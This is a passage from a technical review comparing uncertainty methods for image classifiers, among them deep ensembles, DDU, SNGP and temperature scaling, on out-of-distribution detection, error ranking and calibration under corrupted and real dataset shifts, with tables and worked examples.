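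The ensemble's advantage on near OOD inputs therefore comes largely from one architecture. The advantage is 0.79 points on Wide-ResNet-28-10 and 0.15 on ResNet-110, while DDU is ahead by about 0.1 on the other two. DDU's large lead on house numbers also varies, from eight points on Wide-ResNet-28-10 to between three and four on the two ResNets and less than 0.1 on DenseNet-121. DDU's score hardly changes across the four architectures (87.3 to 88.7), while the ensemble's better score ranges from 79.5 to 88.4. On VGG-16, which has no residual connections, the ensemble's predictive entropy beat feature density on all five pairs.

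### Two scores from one ensemble

Some of these rankings depend on how one scores the ensemble. On Wide-ResNet-28-10, predictive entropy detects CIFAR-100 images better than mutual information does (92.13 vs. 91.33). Mutual information does better on Tiny-ImageNet (90.90 vs. 90.06), with the same networks and CIFAR-10 test images. If the ensemble were scored with mutual information, DDU would tie with it on CIFAR-100 instead of losing to it.

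Neither score is better overall. Predictive entropy is ahead in 11 of the 20 comparisons and mutual information in the other nine. But predictive entropy does better in nine of the 12 comparisons with CIFAR-10 models, while mutual information does better in six of the eight with CIFAR-100 models.

This pattern fits Mukhoti and colleagues' explanation that predictive entropy succeeds because standard benchmarks contain few ambiguous images. The CIFAR-100 classifiers get about a fifth of the familiar test images wrong, so many of those images probably have high entropy and look unfamiliar by that measure. Mutual information should be less affected. Still, four architectures and two training sets are not much evidence.

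The ensemble's two scores differ most on ResNet-50, for CIFAR-100 models tested on Tiny-ImageNet, where predictive entropy scores 77.69 and mutual information 81.59. This 3.9-point gap is larger than DDU's lead over the better ensemble score in all but one of the 20 comparisons. The 77.69 may be a misprint or a failed run, since this is the only case where an ensemble's predictive entropy does worse than a single network's softmax entropy (79.83).

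Softmax entropy can be a poor detector of even far-OOD inputs when some of the training data is ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization on Dirty-MNIST, a dataset they made from equal parts ordinary handwritten digits and ambiguous ones, which were blends of two digits produced by a generative model. They used pictures of clothing as OOD data, which should be easy to detect because clothing looks nothing like digits. Softmax entropy scored only 83.0, because it was also high for the ambiguous digits, while the feature density of the same network scored 99.9. The test did not include an ensemble, so it doesn't show how well an ensemble's mutual information would have done.

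### What the developers of SNGP found

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), who developed SNGP, reported a clearer win over ensembles in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They compared SNGP with an ensemble of ten Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks, averaging over ten seeds, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags.

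AUPR figures are not comparable with AUROC figures, because AUPR depends on how many images of each kind are in the test. SVHN has 26,032 test images and CIFAR-10 has 10,000, so a random score gets an AUPR of about 0.72 on this pair if the SVHN images count as positives. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a random score gets 0.5.

| Method | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN | CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 model, SVHN | CIFAR-100 model, CIFAR-10 |
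|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |
| DUQ | 0.973 | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.732 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |

SNGP outperforms the ensemble in every column. The spreads are mostly about 0.01, so its leads on house numbers (0.026 and 0.035) are fairly secure, while its leads on near-OOD data (0.017 and 0.021) are less so. DUQ slightly outperforms the ensemble on house numbers for the CIFAR-10 model but does worse on both near-OOD tests.

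The two rows above SNGP show the effect of each of its parts alone. For the CIFAR-100 model, spectral normalization or the Gaussian process layer alone left the near-OOD score unchanged at about 0.745. Using both raised it to 0.801, which supports the developers' view that neither part is enough on its own.

The win over the ensemble is less convincing for two reasons. Liu and colleagues scored OOD detection with the Dempster–Shafer metric, which is high when all the logits are small, and they note that it works better for distance-aware models. Predictive entropy or mutual information might have given the ensemble a higher score. Their single network's 0.781 on house numbers is also surprisingly low, perhaps barely above chance, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues later measured an AUROC of 94.44 for the same architecture.

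In those later tests, SNGP trained on CIFAR-100 beat the ensemble at detecting images of house numbers, but this was its only win. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same model did worse than an ordinary softmax network. It is hard to say why the results differ, because Mukhoti and colleagues used entropy as SNGP's score, used five ensemble members instead of ten, and were promoting a rival method. We put little weight on SNGP's advantage over ensembles until a team with no stake in either method reproduces it.

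### Why near inputs are harder for distances and densities

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to measure how far an input lies from the training data. They treat uncertainty estimation as a game in which the model makes a prediction and nature then chooses the label. The data limit nature's choice inside the training domain, but outside it nature can choose the worst label for the model.

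Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the first a probability of q. If the first class turns out to be correct, the Brier score is 2(1 − q)², and otherwise it is 2q². A confident prediction of 0.9 risks a score of 1.62. The worst case is smallest at q = 0.5, where the score is 0.5 whatever happens. With K classes, the best prediction outside the training domain is likewise 1/K for each, and the best prediction overall is a mixture:

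$$p(y \mid x) = p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\,P(\text{in}) + \frac{1}{K}\,P(\text{out}),$$

where P(in) is the probability that the input belongs to the training domain, P(out) is 1 − P(in), and $p_{\text{in}}$ is the prediction learned from the training data. To use this formula, a model has to estimate P(in), and distance from the training data is a natural way to do so.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs by their distance or density in feature space works well as long as those inputs are far from the training data. In their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some CIFAR-100 classes are closely related to CIFAR-10 classes, as pickup trucks are to trucks. A CIFAR-10 classifier that calls a pickup a truck is making an understandable mistake, and a uniform prediction is no longer clearly ideal. A pickup also has wheels, a cab and a windscreen, so its features are likely to be close to those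 of the training trucks. Its distance from the training data is then small and its feature density high, even if the network has no harmful feature collapse.

Whether spectral normalization can help here depends on what distances it preserves. Postels and colleagues doubt that these distances are meaningful, but Liu and colleagues argue that the upper and lower bounds together favour meaningful distances over pixel-by-pixel ones.

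The results don't settle whether spectral normalization preserves meaningful differences between photographs. When Mukhoti and colleagues added it to a CIFAR-100 model, the AUROC of the model's feature density rose from 78.13 to 83.13 on Tiny-ImageNet but did not change on house numbers, as one would expect if it preserves those differences. For the CIFAR-10 model, however, AUROC rose more on house numbers (1.8 points) than on either set of photographs (about 0.4).

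Ensembling, by contrast, mainly adds uncertainty near the boundaries between classes, according to Liu and colleagues (2022). A one-dimensional example shows why this could help with near-OOD inputs. Suppose a network's feature values are normally distributed around 0 for cats and around 4 for dogs, each with a standard deviation of 1. A fox, which is a CIFAR-100 class, lands at 2, halfway between them, and an odd-looking cat lands at −2.

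Both clusters contribute to the density at the fox's position, 2, but only the cat cluster contributes noticeably at the odd cat's, −2. The density is therefore twice as high for the fox, and a density score wrongly ranks the cat as less familiar. Suppose five networks share these features but place the boundary between cats and dogs at slightly different points between 1.5 and 2.5. They disagree about the fox but agree about the odd cat, so the ensemble correctly ranks the fox as less familiar. If a house number lands at 12, its density is practically zero, so the density score detects it, but the ensemble misses it because all five networks confidently classify it as a dog.

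Real ensembles are better at far OOD detection than this example suggests, because their members also learn different features. In tests by Mukhoti and colleagues on Wide-ResNet-28-10, replacing one softmax network with an ensemble raised the CIFAR-10 model's AUROC by 3.3 points on house numbers and 2.7 on CIFAR-100. For the CIFAR-100 model, the gains were 2.1 points on house numbers and 1.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. The ensemble thus helped at least as much with far inputs as with near ones. DDU's gains over the softmax baseline favored far inputs more strongly, at 3.4 points on house numbers and 2.0 on CIFAR-100 for the first model, and 10.1 on house numbers and 1.6 on Tiny-ImageNet for the second. DDU's relative weakness on near inputs seems to come from density helping less there, rather than from ensembles being especially good at them.

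If the two approaches respond to different things, combining them should work better than either alone. Liu and colleagues (2022) recommend this, and suggest building ensembles of SNGP models where resources allow.

### How much of the DUMs' success comes from DCU?

Postels and colleagues conclude from their OOD tests that DUMs can outperform MC dropout and deep ensembles. The table gives their AUROC figures as percentages.

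| Method | CIFAR-10 model, STL10 | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN | CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 model, STL10 | CIFAR-100 model, SVHN | CIFAR-100 model, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 68.6 | 88.5 | 82.0 | 77.2 | 84.6 | 73.5 |
| Ensemble | 87.5 | 93.7 | 75.8 | 80.1 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
| DUQ | 63.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | – | – | – |
| SNGP | 72.6 | 92.5 | 86.1 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 68.6 |
| MIR | 75.2 | 91.6 | 84.0 | 78.9 | 80.9 | 66.3 |
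| DDU | 73.7 | 66.3 | 63.8 | 69.8 | 80.9 | 76.4 |
| DCU | 72.5 | 99.2 | 92.1 | 79.8 | 97.8 | 75.5 |

The claim is true of DCU, which has the highest score in three of the six columns, by more than five points each time. Without DCU, a DUM comes first in only two columns. In one, DDU scores 76.4 and the ensemble 75.6, but their spreads of 1.9 and 0.7 points overlap. In the other, SNGP scores 86.1 with the CIFAR-10 model tested on CIFAR-100. On house numbers, the ensemble or MC dropout scores higher than every DUM except DCU.

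These results are hard to interpret because DCU is the only method here with contrastive pretraining. Its network classifies 94.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 91.0% for the ensemble and 86.0% to 90.3% for the other DUMs. DDU and MIR also use class Gaussians but lack the pretraining, and they score 66.3 and 91.6 on house numbers, while DCU scores 99.2. This suggests that the pretrained features matter more than the Gaussians. Postels and colleagues did not test an ensemble whose members had the same pretraining, which would be a fair comparison. The pretraining also does not help everywhere, since DCU and the ensemble are level for the CIFAR-100 model tested on CIFAR-10.

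After training on CIFAR-10, SNGP beats the ensemble by ten points at detecting CIFAR-100 inputs. This contradicts the idea that ensembles do better on near OOD data, but the gap may reflect an unusually poor ensemble, or a poor choice of score for it. The ensemble scores 75.8, below MC dropout's 82.0, even though it classifies more images correctly. With the same ResNet-50 architecture, Mukhoti and colleagues obtained 89.87 for an ensemble and 88.91 for a single softmax network, both higher than SNGP's 86.1. When the model is instead trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 is unfamiliar, the ensemble beats SNGP by seven points.

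DDU's results differ even more between the two studies. On ResNet-50, its AUROC for a CIFAR-10 model tested on CIFAR-100 is 89.98 in one and 63.8 in the other, probably because of differences in training, tuning and network details. Results also vary a lot within the second study. SNGP's score for the CIFAR-100 model on house numbers has a spread of 11.2 points over five runs, so its 5.4-point lead over the ensemble there is weak evidence that it is better. The table has no softmax baseline for OOD detection, so readers can't tell whether the weaker DUMs improve on an ordinary network.

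### Is STL10 a fair test?

In these tests, the ensemble beats the DUMs most clearly on STL10, where it scores 87.5 for the CIFAR-10 model and the best DUM, MIR, scores 75.2. Nine of STL10's ten classes are also in CIFAR-10, and the tenth is monkeys. Nearly all of its photographs therefore belong to classes that a CIFAR-10 classifier was trained on, but they look different because they come from another source and have a higher original resolution.

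Suppose a detector gave every monkey a higher uncertainty than every CIFAR-10 image, and gave images from the other nine classes the same distribution of uncertainties as CIFAR-10. Since the classes are equally large, its AUROC would be 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50, or 55. The detector would look nearly useless, even though it had found every image that the classifier can't label correctly. To reach 87.5, the ensemble must have given high uncertainty to many pictures of cats, ships and other things it was trained to recognize.

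The STL10 result for the CIFAR-10 model should therefore not count as OOD detection in the sense used here. Tiny-ImageNet has the same problem to a lesser degree, since its 200 classes include tabby cats, golden retrievers, bullfrogs and sports cars. STL10 is a fairer test for the CIFAR-100 model because the classes overlap much less. On that test, the ensemble (80.1), DCU (79.8) and MIR (78.9) are too close to separate, given spreads of 1.4 to 2.5 points.

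The ensemble's high uncertainty on STL10 may still be useful. A network trained on CIFAR-10 probably makes more mistakes on photographs from another source, and if so, its uncertainty should be higher on them. It then matters whether the uncertainty is highest on the images the network gets wrong, which an OOD AUROC doesn't measure.

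## Which uncertainty tracks errors better as images are corrupted?

On corrupted CIFAR images, deep ensembles ranked their errors better than any of the six DUMs that Postels and colleagues tested, and MC dropout did about as well as the ensembles. In tests by SNGP's developers, however, its probabilities were about as well calibrated as those of a ten-model ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-10 and much better calibrated on corrupted CIFAR-100. Part of that advantage may come from how SNGP scales its probabilities rather than from its sensitivity to distance.

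### Error ranking on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C

For each of the 15 corruptions, Postels and colleagues pooled the clean images with all five severities (60,000 predictions) and computed one correctness AUROC and one rAULC. They then averaged each metric over the corruptions. The accuracy columns below are for clean images only.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | CIFAR-10-C rAULC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100-C AUROC | CIFAR-100-C rAULC |
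|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.882 | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.610 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| MC dropout | 0.885 | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.615 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Ensemble | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.628 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 0.903 | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.611 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| DDU | 0.884 | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.339 |
| MIR | 0.889 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.617 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| DUQ | 0.860 | 0.773 | 0.614 | – | – | – |
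| DCU | 0.945 | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.642 | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| PostNet | 0.882 | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.520 | 0.743 | 0.603 |

Given one wrong and one correct prediction from CIFAR-10-C, the ensemble assigns higher uncertainty to the correct one 15% of the time. SNGP does so 17% of the time, the softmax baseline 22% and DDU 33%.

On both measures and both datasets, the ensemble and MC dropout beat every DUM, SNGP beats the softmax baseline, and DDU comes last by a wide margin. SNGP closes more of the gap between the softmax baseline and the ensemble by AUROC (75% on CIFAR-10-C and 42% on CIFAR-100-C) than by rAULC (46% and 23%).

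Other comparisons change with the measure. On CIFAR-10-C, MC dropout has the higher AUROC and the ensemble the higher rAULC, while on CIFAR-100-C the reverse is true. These gaps are all below 0.02 and the table has no spreads, so there is no good reason to prefer either method. MIR, DCU and PostNet are slightly above the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10-C by AUROC and slightly below it by rAULC. On CIFAR-100-C, MIR and DCU are below the baseline on both measures, and PostNet is below it by AUROC but marginally above it by rAULC.

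The two measures can disagree because rAULC penalizes confident errors more heavily. Suppose N predictions are in order of rising uncertainty, with an error at position r. The error lowers the accuracy on the answered inputs by 1/k whenever the model answers k inputs, for every k from r to N. Its total cost to the average accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=r}^{N}\frac{1}{k} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{N}{r}.$$

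When predictions are ordered from most to least confident, an error at rank r lowers the AUROC roughly in proportion to the number of predictions after it, N − r. Moving an error from the middle of the order to the most confident 1% therefore doubles its effect on the AUROC but multiplies its effect on the average accuracy by 6.6 (from ln 2 to ln 100). For example, DUQ's AUROC on CIFAR-10-C is only 0.009 below the baseline's, but its rAULC is 0.094 below, which suggests that more of DUQ's errors are among its most confident predictions.

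The choice of score may have put the ensemble at a disadvantage. Postels and colleagues scored the ensemble and MC dropout by mutual information, and the softmax baseline by entropy. Mutual information leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, but ambiguous images also cause errors. Predictive entropy would flag these images, so it might have ranked the ensemble's errors even better. On the other hand, the appendix describes ensembles of ten, twice the usual size, which may have helped the ensemble.

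A method's accuracy does not explain how well its uncertainty ranks errors. DCU is the most accurate method on both datasets because of its contrastive pretraining, but it ranks errors no better than the softmax baseline overall, even though it was by far the best at detecting house numbers in the same paper. A feature density depends on where an image lies among the training features, not on whether the classifier labels it correctly.

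Postels and colleagues also plotted both measures separately for each severity. As the corruption gets worse, accuracy falls similarly for every method except DCU. The DUMs rank errors worse than the ensemble and MC dropout across the severities, and the density-based DUMs do worst. The DUMs also do worse than the ensemble and MC dropout in the pooled figures, which should have favoured the DUMs.

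### SNGP's probabilities on clean and corrupted images

SNGP outputs probabilities, so its calibration can be compared directly with an ensemble's. In their 2022 paper, SNGP's developers, Liu and colleagues, report ECE and negative log-likelihood (NLL). The NLL is the average of −log p over the test images, where p is the probability the model gives the true label. An image adds 0.11 to the sum if its true label gets a probability of 0.9, and 4.61 if it gets 0.01. Like the Brier score, the NLL measures both accuracy and calibration, and lower values are better.

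All the networks below are Wide-ResNet-28-10, and the figures are averages over ten seeds. Each cell gives the result on clean images, then on corrupted ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.028 / 0.153 | 0.183 / 1.042 | 0.107 / 0.258 | 0.941 / 2.663 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.027 / 0.150 | 0.179 / 1.019 | 0.111 / 0.268 | 0.951 / 2.727 |
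| Gaussian process layer only | 0.017 / 0.100 | 0.149 / 0.761 | 0.034 / 0.059 | 0.767 / 1.918 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.017 / 0.099 | 0.149 / 0.745 | 0.030 / 0.060 | 0.761 / 1.919 |
| MC dropout | 0.013 / 0.099 | 0.145 / 0.829 | 0.031 / 0.136 | 0.762 / 2.198 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.011 / 0.092 | 0.124 / 0.768 | 0.041 / 0.146 | 0.674 / 2.078 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 0.009 / 0.042 | 0.114 / 0.590 | 0.028 / 0.064 | 0.635 / 1.752 |

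On clean images, SNGP and the ensemble have similar ECE: the ensemble's is lower by 0.006 on CIFAR-10, and SNGP's is lower by 0.011 on CIFAR-100. On corrupted images, the CIFAR-10 gap is almost unchanged at 0.007, which is less than SNGP's spread of 0.008. But the CIFAR-100 gap widens to 0.086 in SNGP's favour, with spreads of 0.004 or less. Compared with the softmax baseline, SNGP reduces ECE on corrupted images by 35% on CIFAR-10 and 77% on CIFAR-100.

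The ensemble has a lower (better) NLL than SNGP on clean images but a higher one on corrupted images. SNGP's lead on corrupted CIFAR-10 is within its spread of 0.026, so only its lead on corrupted CIFAR-100 is secure. On corrupted CIFAR-100, the NLLs correspond to a geometric mean probability for the true label of 14.7% for SNGP, 12.5% for the ensemble and 7.0% for the softmax baseline. SNGP has the better NLL there even though it classifies fewer images correctly than the ensemble (55.3% against 57.6%), because its better calibration outweighs the extra mistakes.

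An ensemble of SNGPs has the best NLL in all four conditions. On corrupted CIFAR-10, its ECE is less than half that of either a single SNGP or the plain ensemble. On corrupted CIFAR-100, ensembling does not improve SNGP's ECE, and the improvement in NLL comes with higher accuracy.

These results do not contradict the finding that ensembles rank errors better than SNGP. Postels and colleagues used a different architecture, measured a different property, and scored SNGP by the Dempster–Shafer metric rather than by its probabilities. Still, SNGP's own developers reported the good calibration results, while the error-ranking results come from an independent team.

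### Good rankings with bad probabilities

A method can rank predictions well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities, because ranking measures use only the order of the scores. IsoMax+, another single-network method in Liu and colleagues' tests, is an extreme case. It classifies images by their distance to a learned prototype for each class. On CIFAR-10 it is 95.6% accurate, and its top probability separates CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.918, slightly better than the ensemble's 0.914. But its ECE on clean images is 0.525 because it is badly underconfident, with an average confidence that must be only about 43%.

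Under corruption, IsoMax+'s ECE improves to 0.439 because its accuracy drops by 16.5 points, closer to its low confidence, and not because the classifier has become more trustworthy. A change in ECE under shift is therefore hard to interpret without also looking at accuracy.

Conversely, a classifier that is right 88% of the time and assigns 88% confidence to every prediction has an ECE of zero but a correctness AUROC of 0.5, so a user could not tell from its confidence which predictions to check.

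A raw density has no ECE because it is not a probability, and its size depends on arbitrary units. Suppose the feature vector contains 100 numbers and all of them double. Refitting the Gaussians then lowers every log-density by 100 × ln 2, or about 69, but doesn't change how the images rank by density. The classifier's predictions also stay the same if the output layer is rescaled to match.

A curve fitted on held-out data could convert each density into a probability that the prediction is correct. This would allow an ECE to be computed, but the result would depend on the fitted curve as much as on the density. An increasing curve would also keep the densities in the same order, so DDU would still rank errors poorly.

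### What a temperature repairs, and what it leaves

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one fitted constant, which corrects the general level of confidence without changing the predicted labels. With two classes, it also preserves the order of inputs by confidence, and with more classes it usually changes that order only a little. Temperature scaling can therefore fix an overconfident network's ECE with little effect on how well its confidence ranks errors.

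Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 4 on every clean image, and so a confidence of 98%, but is right only 88% of the time. A temperature of about 2 lowers the confidence to 88% and removes the calibration error. Corruption then reduces the logit gap to 3 and the accuracy to 60%. Without scaling, the confidence would be 95%, which is 35 points too high. With the old temperature it is 82%, still 22 points too high. Matching the accuracy would take a temperature of about 7.4, and nobody can find that value from clean images.

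The 2019 tests by Ovadia and colleagues show a similar pattern on corrupted CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling closed 87% of the gap in ECE between the softmax baseline and the ensemble at the median, and 61% at the upper quartile, where the corruptions are harder.

SNGP can adapt where a fixed temperature cannot. Liu and colleagues approximate its prediction as

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\mathrm{var}(x)}}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\pi}{8},$$

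where var(x) is the variance of the Gaussian process at the input. The square root acts as a temperature that differs from image to image and rises with distance from the training data. With a logit gap of 4 and two classes, the confidence is 98% at a variance of 0, 91% at a variance of 5 and 79% at a variance of 20.

The overall size of the variance depends on the kernel amplitude. Liu and colleagues choose the amplitude by minimizing the NLL on a small held-out set, which they note is similar to choosing a temperature. SNGP thus combines a general correction of confidence with one that depends on distance, and its good ECE could come from either.

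The 2022 results for SNGP's separate parts suggest that preserving distances contributes little to its calibration. Spectral normalization alone barely changes the ECE on corrupted images, while the Gaussian process layer alone does as well as the full method. In the same team's 2020 OOD results, by contrast, SNGP needed both parts. A Gaussian process layer does not guarantee good calibration, though. When Liu and colleagues combined it with DUQ's gradient penalty, the ECE on corrupted images was 0.149 on CIFAR-10 and 0.269 on CIFAR-100, no better than the softmax baseline's.

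The team's 2020 calibration tests also favoured using both parts. The Gaussian process layer alone had an ECE of 0.175 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.166 on corrupted CIFAR-100, compared with 0.090 and 0.117 for SNGP. In 2022 the layer alone did much better, at 0.100 and 0.059. SNGP's ECE fell by about half on corrupted CIFAR-100 but rose slightly on corrupted CIFAR-10. The plain ensemble had a better NLL than SNGP on both corrupted datasets in 2020, but SNGP overtook it in 2022. The 2020 formulas have no adjustable amplitude, so fitting one later may explain some of these differences. Other training details may also have changed.

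Liu and colleagues do not list a softmax network with a fitted temperature, the obvious control, among their methods for CIFAR. The softmax baseline's ECE of 0.107 on clean CIFAR-100 images suggests that its logits were not rescaled, since a fitted temperature would normally remove most of an error that large. SNGP's advantage over the baseline therefore probably overstates how much its sensitivity to distance helps. Its advantage over the ensemble may too, because Liu and colleagues could also have fitted a temperature for the ensemble.

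### Calibration under real shifts in 2025

Software produces the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, and methods that work on them may not work on images from a new hospital scanner. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested calibration on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, including mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides with other stains, and wildlife photographs from other places. They trained 420 networks, some from random weights and some by fine-tuning foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images. They measured ECE and the Brier score but not error ranking.

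For single networks, a small change to temperature scaling helped on all eight tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for fitting the temperature. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. With these extra images, plain temperature scaling did at least as well under shift as a newer method designed for it. This is probably because no label fits the textures, so including them raises the fitted temperature and lowers confidence on every image. That would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse.

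Ensembles remained one of the most effective remedies. Each combined three networks drawn at random from those already trained, and the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever calibration method was used. Fitting a temperature for each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while fitting one after averaging often gave better calibration on familiar images. Averaging lowers confidence where the members disagree, which makes an ensemble of calibrated members somewhat underconfident on familiar images but improves its calibration on shifted ones. Fitting a temperature after averaging probably undoes this reduction in confidence.

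The texture images that helped single networks often made ensembles worse. On the retina, mammography and tissue-slide tasks, they raised the ensembles' ECE even under shift. A technique that improves a single network's calibration may therefore fail on an ensemble, and a comparison that applies the same technique to both can disadvantage one of them.

The study does not include a DUM, but it does include a related method, density-aware calibration (DAC), which adjusts the temperature for each image according to the distance between its features and their nearest neighbours. DAC helped considerably on mammograms, changed little on several other tasks, and made calibration under shift worse on tissue slides when combined with two of the calibration methods. This is some evidence that distance in feature space is an unreliable guide to how far confidence should fall under real shifts. But DAC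 corrects a network after ordinary training, whereas SNGP trains its features and output layer together, so SNGP might do better.

Single networks can also improve their probabilities with less computation than a Gaussian process requires. Roschewitz and colleagues added label smoothing and entropy regularization to the training loss, both of which discourage extreme confidence. Among networks trained from random weights, and before any correction after training, this combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of them it halved the ECE of ordinary training. Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from random weights, whatever the calibration method, and ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results overall. A test of SNGP against current alternatives would need to include a single network trained with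 the combined loss and an ensemble with a temperature fitted for each member, both of which are missing from Liu and colleagues' CIFAR comparison.

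## Why can a score detect unfamiliar inputs and still miss the model's mistakes?

Feature density measures how typical an input is of the training data. But classifiers also make many mistakes on typical inputs, because two classes can overlap where training examples are plentiful. Inputs there get high density scores even though they are hard to label.

### Typical inputs and ambiguous ones

Suppose a network reduces each image to a single number. The numbers for two equally common classes are normally distributed, with means of −1.5 and 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier places the boundary at 0 and gets 6.7% of inputs wrong. In the table, class entropy is the entropy of the two class probabilities, and its maximum is 0.693.

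| Feature value | Density | Class entropy | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, midway between the classes | 0.130 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 1.5, the centre of one class | 0.202 | 0.060 | 1.1% |
| 5, far beyond that class | 0.0004 | 0.000005 | 0.00003% |

The midpoint has almost two thirds of the density of a class centre, so its density score is fairly ordinary, even though the classifier can only guess there. The value 5 has about a 300th of the midpoint's density, but its class entropy is close to zero. If that input belongs to one of the two classes, its label is practically certain. If it comes from outside the training distribution, the label may be meaningless, and the low density is the only sign of a problem.

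About 18% of inputs have a lower density than the midpoint. Someone who checked them all would find about one error per 4,000 inputs. Checking the same number of inputs with the highest class entropy would catch three quarters of all errors. The correctness AUROC is about 0.66 for density and 0.90 for entropy.

Density can even do worse than chance at detecting mistakes. If the class centres move to −1 and 1, the classes overlap so much that density is highest at the midpoint. Density then ranks inputs in exactly the opposite order to entropy, and its correctness AUROC falls to about 0.20.

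DUQ's distances have a similar weakness. With centres at −1.5 and 1.5, the midpoint and the value 3 are both 1.5 from the nearest centre, so they get the same uncertainty. But the classifier is wrong half the time at the midpoint and only about once in 8,000 times at 3.

Real networks compute hundreds of features, and many may have little to do with the label. Postels and colleagues give this as a reason why density scores rank errors poorly. They accept that an input's position in feature space is related to whether the model labels it correctly, but the features also carry other information that makes them a poor guide to correctness.

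If the example had 100 more features, each with a standard normal distribution and unrelated to the class, their combined log-density would vary between images with a standard deviation of √(100/2), or about 7.1. The log-density at the midpoint is only 0.44 lower than at a class centre, which is much smaller than this variation. Density would therefore rank errors hardly better than chance, while the class probabilities would stay the same.

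The safeguards against feature collapse are meant to preserve information that the classifier might otherwise discard. Some of this information, such as an odd background, may reveal that an image is unfamiliar without affecting its label, so preserving it could improve OOD detection but harm error ranking. This is probably not the whole explanation, because MIR is also trained to preserve such information, yet it ranked errors better than DDU on corrupted images.

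### Do fixed weights explain the poor ranking?

In an appendix, Postels and colleagues suggest another cause. They write the distribution of the features z, given the training inputs X and labels Y, as an integral over both inputs x and network weights θ:

$$p(z \mid X,Y) = \int_\theta \left( \int_x p(z \mid x,\theta)\, p(x \mid X,Y)\, dx \right) q(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

The inner integral describes where the features of plausible inputs land in a network with given weights. The outer integral averages this over all the weights that are plausible given the training data, using an approximate distribution q(θ). A DUM has only one set of trained weights, $\hat\theta$. It in effect puts all the probability of q(θ) on that set, and the outer integral disappears:

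$$p(z \mid X,Y) \approx \int_x p(z \mid x,\hat\theta)\, p(x \mid X,Y)\, dx.$$

The remaining integral covers the variation between inputs, which they think accounts for the good OOD detection of DUMs. It omits the variation between plausible networks, so they argue that the method underestimates the uncertainty of its predictions and is a poor guide to errors. In the one-feature example, two other networks might place the boundary at −0.3 and 0.3. They would disagree about an input at 0.2, which is a reason to doubt its label, but the density from a single network doesn't reflect this.

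The results on corrupted images only partly fit this argument. Ensembles and MC dropout, which use many sets of weights, ranked errors best. But the softmax baseline ranked errors much better than DDU did, even though both use a single fixed set of weights. Fixed weights may help explain why the softmax baseline does worse than an ensemble, but not why DDU's density score does worse than the softmax baseline.

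SNGP is a less clear counterexample. It trains one network and ranked errors better than the softmax baseline, but its output layer is a Gaussian process whose variance represents many possible output layers, so SNGP keeps a small part of the outer integral. Postels and colleagues instead stress that SNGP is the only DUM they tested that derives its uncertainty from its predictive distribution.

Restoring the outer integral would probably not fix the problem. If two classes overlap in every plausible network, an input between them remains typical after averaging. Separately trained networks may also encode the same image in unrelated coordinates, so one would have to score the image in each network and average the scores, rather than pool the features into one distribution. If the average over several DDU networks ranked errors much better than one network does, that would support the appendix's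 argument. Until someone shows this, we think DDU ranks errors poorly more because typicality differs from ambiguity than because its weights are fixed.

### DDU's two scores

Mukhoti and colleagues designed DDU to use density together with softmax entropy, rather than density alone as an error score. The procedure checks density first. If it is low, the input counts as OOD, and the user should not trust the prediction. If it is high, the softmax entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous or clear. Density comes first because softmax entropy measures ambiguity only for familiar inputs. An input that never occurs in the training distribution has no true class frequencies for the softmax output to match.

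The class Gaussians could in principle supply both scores, because Bayes' rule turns them into class probabilities. Mukhoti and colleagues explain why this may not work well. For a label y and features z,

$$\log q(y,z) = \log q(y \mid z) + \log q(z).$$

The first term on the right must be high for good class probabilities, and the second for a good density estimate. Fitting one Gaussian per class maximizes their sum, but not necessarily either term.

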